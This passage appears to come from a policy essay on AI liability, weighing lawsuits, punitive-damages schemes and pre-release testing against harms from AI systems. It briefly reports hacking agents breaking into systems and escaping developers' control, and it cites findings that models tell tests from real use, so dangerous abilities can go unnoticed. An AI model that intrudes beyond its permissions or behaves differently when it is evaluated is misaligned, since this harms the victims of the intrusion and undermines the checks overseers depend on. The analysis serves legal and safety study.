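The patch lag is a poor measure for very large harms. Counting from the first harm is reasonable when the first victim is one of many and a new rule can protect the rest. If the first event is a disaster, the useful time to act is before it happens, because even a faster response than Massachusetts's to upskirting would do little for the people already killed.

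The cases are also weak evidence about deterrence, because they include only harms that happened. If a company fixed a dangerous system before releasing it because it feared a lawsuit, that success would not appear among them. General law and regulation may therefore both work better than their records suggest.

Alexander and colleagues think existing legal categories may be enough for today's difficult liability cases. But they also think these cases foreshadow much harder ones as AI systems become more autonomous. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports their view. Nobody was physically hurt, but the incident already raises problems about intent and foreseeability that the law has not solved.

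The incident is mildly encouraging for Weil's scheme. In a discussion below his 2024 summary, he concedes that it "wouldn't work very well" if companies expect small accidents to be rare, because courts could then seldom award the punitive damages meant to deter large ones. Hacking agents seem to produce smaller accidents first. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and Anthropic found three intrusions of its own. Courts could use such incidents to make developers more careful, but only if someone discovers them and has a loss to sue over.

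Other harms might occur without such warning. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The first documented harm of that kind could be an epidemic, so neither a lawsuit nor a quick amendment would come in time to prevent it. Rules that require testing before release could apply earlier, but they would depend on reliable tests. Bengio and colleagues also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.
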